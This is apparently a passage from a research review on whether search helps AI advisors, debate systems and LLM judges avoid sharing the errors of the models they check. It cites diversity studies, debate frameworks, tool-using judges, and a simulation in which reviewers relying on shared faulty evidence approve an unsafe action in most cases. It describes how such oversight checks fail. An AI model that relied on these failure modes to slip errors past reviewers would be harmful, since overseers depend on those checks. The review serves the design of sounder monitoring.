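Retrieval does make models' answers more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each topic. Software split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity of a model's output is

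**D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).**

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 97 per cent of the output and the others 1 per cent each, diversity falls to about 1.2.

The average model scored about 940 for diversity when it wrote from stored knowledge alone, and about 1,600 when it also received paragraphs from search results. The text of the top 40 Google results scored 3,110, 18.7 per cent higher than GPT-5, the most diverse model. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic.

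A wider range of claims shows that retrieval moves a model away from its usual answers, but not that two models have become independent, because Wright and colleagues measured the variety within each model's output. They gave every model paragraphs from the same 20 search results on a topic, so two models could each make hundreds of new claims and still copy the same mistake from the same page. They also didn't check whether the claims were true, so new false claims raised the variety score as much as new true ones.

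Independent models don't have to give diverse answers, since models that are usually right will usually agree. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, partly avoid this problem by counting only valid answers. They found that leading models often repeat a small set of familiar answers even when many are valid. This matters more for open questions than for an advisor checking a fact.

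The study by Wright and colleagues suggests that a search is likely to help most on topics where the search results are diverse. They ran their searches from the United States, and the correlation between the diversity of the results and how much retrieval helped was 0.73 across 12 countries and a set of general topics. For five of the eight countries they compared, models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one. An advisor that searches in the local language may therefore find evidence that neither it nor the agent has stored, although nobody tested this.

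### Debates with retrieved evidence

In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. This could correct a shared error if one model finds new evidence. Without new evidence, the models may only come to agree. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran three rounds of debate with teams of five copies of a model. The spread of answers shrank by 93 per cent, while the error common to a model's answers on each question changed by less than 1 per cent.

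Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained about as much accuracy as models that debated. A software fault showed some debaters the wrong number for another debater's answer, but excluding the affected teams didn't change the result for copies of one model. Agreement reached through debate is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Methods of adding evidence differ in whether the debaters use the same sources. In *Learning to Break* (2023), the system searches Wikipedia and Google once and puts the results in a common pool, from which each debater selects evidence. If the search returns only pages that repeat a misconception, no debater can correct it.

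*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also gathers the evidence before the debate, but divides it by side. One debater presents the evidence for a claim, the other the evidence against it, and a judge decides whether to continue. This ensures that the judge receives any correcting evidence in the collection but, like the common pool, it can't supply evidence that the first stage missed.

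*MAD-Fact* (2025) lets each of three debaters run its own searches. Under one rule, each debater chooses whether to search before the first round based on its confidence, while under another, all three must search. Optional searching reduces the number of searches, but three models that are equally confident in a misconception may all choose not to search. Compulsory searching avoids this, although three similar queries may still return much the same pages.

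*Tool-MAD* (2026) separates sources most clearly, with one debater retrieving from a document collection and the other searching the web. Each can fetch new evidence in every round, after reading the other's answer. Because that answer may be wrong and could influence the search, a debater's first search is more independent than its later ones. The judge also receives a score for how accurately each answer reflects the retrieved documents. The score discourages made-up claims, but an answer that accurately repeats a false page would also score well.

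All four systems are designed to improve the final verdict. We can't tell from its accuracy how often the debaters began with the same error, or whether a newly retrieved page or an argument corrected it. To find out, researchers would have to record each debater's answer before and after every search and count the questions on which the debaters made the same error.

### Judges that can use tools

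An AI judge reads answers written by another model and decides which is right or better, much as an advisor reviews an agent's answer. Without outside evidence, it will tend to approve errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade weaker ones by comparing answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underestimated models better than itself because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

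Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave LLM judges tools to check answers. To test the judges on factual writing, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each question, then added factual errors to one of them. The judge had to pick the unaltered answer. Its tool split each answer into factual statements and searched the web for evidence on each.

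With a simple prompt, a GPT-4o judge chose correctly 63 per cent of the time without search and 81 per cent with it. With a longer prompt, which among other things told it to write its own answer first, the judge chose correctly 78 per cent of the time without search and 80 per cent with it. The longer prompt alone therefore produced most of the gain that search did, and an advisor may also benefit from answering the question before it reads the agent's answer.

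This test doesn't measure shared errors, because the researchers inserted the mistakes by hand and there is no reason to think the judge believed them. The judge could use the web, while the model that wrote the answers apparently did not. But a judge can spot an inserted error from stored knowledge alone, which it can't do with a misconception it shares.

Two other tests by Findeis and colleagues used real mistakes by models, although the tools ran code instead of searching the web. In the first, the judges compared correct solutions to 310 difficult programming problems with failed solutions by GPT-4. The GPT-4o judge with the longer prompt picked the correct solution 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. With the code tool, it did so 72 per cent of the time. The lower score may reflect the judge's preference for the style of a related model as well as its failure to see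 the errors.

The second test used 116 maths problems that GPT-4o had failed, so a GPT-4o judge had to choose between the right answer and its own model's wrong one. The judges with tools reached only about 56 per cent, and the longer prompt without tools did better than all of them. So a tool can correct a related model's errors, but it doesn't always do so. The 34-point gain in programming may overstate how much search would help, because running a program tests a solution directly, whereas a web search returns what other people have written.

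### Grok and Perplexity on the same posts

Users of the social network X can ask two chatbots from different companies, Grok and Perplexity, to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false, and the remaining third fell between agreement and direct contradiction.

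Grok and Perplexity clearly don't behave as copies of one advisor. But they can agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one, so their agreement rate doesn't measure how often they share errors. It also doesn't show whether they read the same pages. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5 per cent of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7 per cent of the time. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from posts that are hard to rate.

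Grok and Perplexity have made at least one error together. During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. According to NewsGuard, the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity confirmed the claim, and Perplexity's referred to "multiple credible reports". Six of the 11 chatbots NewsGuard tested also repeated it. The chatbots probably took the claim from the web, as with the false story about the Moldovan politician. We can't estimate from one selected case how often such joint errors occur.

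### A stronger advisor without its own search

An advisor can help an agent a lot without retrieving any evidence itself. Anthropic tested its advisor tool on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 19.7 per cent alone and 41.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Haiku could search the web and open pages in both conditions, while Opus had no tools.

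The 21.5-point gain therefore didn't come from a separate search by the advisor. Opus may have reasoned better about the pages Haiku had found, noticed that an answer didn't fit all the clues, or suggested a better query, which Haiku then used to fetch new evidence.

The result also shows that a study could easily overstate the effect of search. Suppose a developer adds a large advisor with search to a small agent that previously worked alone, and the score doubles. Most of that gain might have come from the larger model. To isolate the effect of search, the developer would have to test the same advisor with and without it.

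Anthropic reports these figures itself, from one attempt per question. It doesn't report how many questions both models would have got wrong in the same way. Haiku with its advisor scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, although it cost 85 per cent less per task. A developer concerned only with accuracy would have done better with a stronger agent. BrowseComp's questions are about obscure facts, so many of Haiku's errors were probably failed searches, which a capable advisor can help with even if it knows nothing about the subject.

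### Search for neither model, one or both

No published study appears to have measured an agent's errors together with its advisor's while giving search to neither, only the agent, only the advisor, or both. The evidence for each of these four conditions comes from different models, questions and measures.

| Agent searches | Advisor searches | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Error correlations in Kim and colleagues and Fortuna and Bertalanič |
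| No | Yes | Kale's comparison of each model with itself |
| Yes | No | BrowseComp scores from Anthropic |
| Yes | Yes | Agreement between Grok and Perplexity in Renault and colleagues |

The closest attempt at a joint test is a simulation in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), in which three reviewers are given faulty evidence and approve an action if at least two of them accept it. When the reviewers shared the evidence, they approved the unsafe action in 97.3 per cent of cases. Different model labels lowered this only to 96.8 per cent, but separate routes to the evidence lowered it to 6.7 per cent. Disagreement among the reviewers rose from 26 to 91 per cent, which would give an agent a clear reason to stop and check.

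These numbers follow from how the researchers programmed the fault to spread, so they illustrate the theory of common causes without testing it. Real models also share training and search the same web, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the fall from 97 to 7 per cent would occur with real models.

A real test would use the same agent, advisor and questions in all four conditions. When both models search, the test would need two versions, one in which the advisor reads the pages the agent retrieved and one in which the advisor runs its own search first. It should report the number of shared errors as well as J, because giving the agent search changes which questions it gets wrong.

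Suppose that, without search, the agent gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the advisor repeats 10 of those errors, so J is 0.5. With search for both, the agent gets 8 wrong and the advisor repeats 6. J rises to 0.75 because the remaining errors are those that search doesn't correct, even though shared errors fall from 10 to 6. The user is better off, but the advisor's agreement is a weaker check on the remaining errors.

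Such a test needn't be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in J from 0.6 to 0.4, researchers would need about 100 agent errors in each condition, or about 500 questions if the agent gets a fifth of them wrong. They would need fewer if the advisor answered the same questions with and without search. Testing popular misconceptions would take more work, since a current model may get so few of these questions wrong that researchers would have to screen thousands to find 100 errors.
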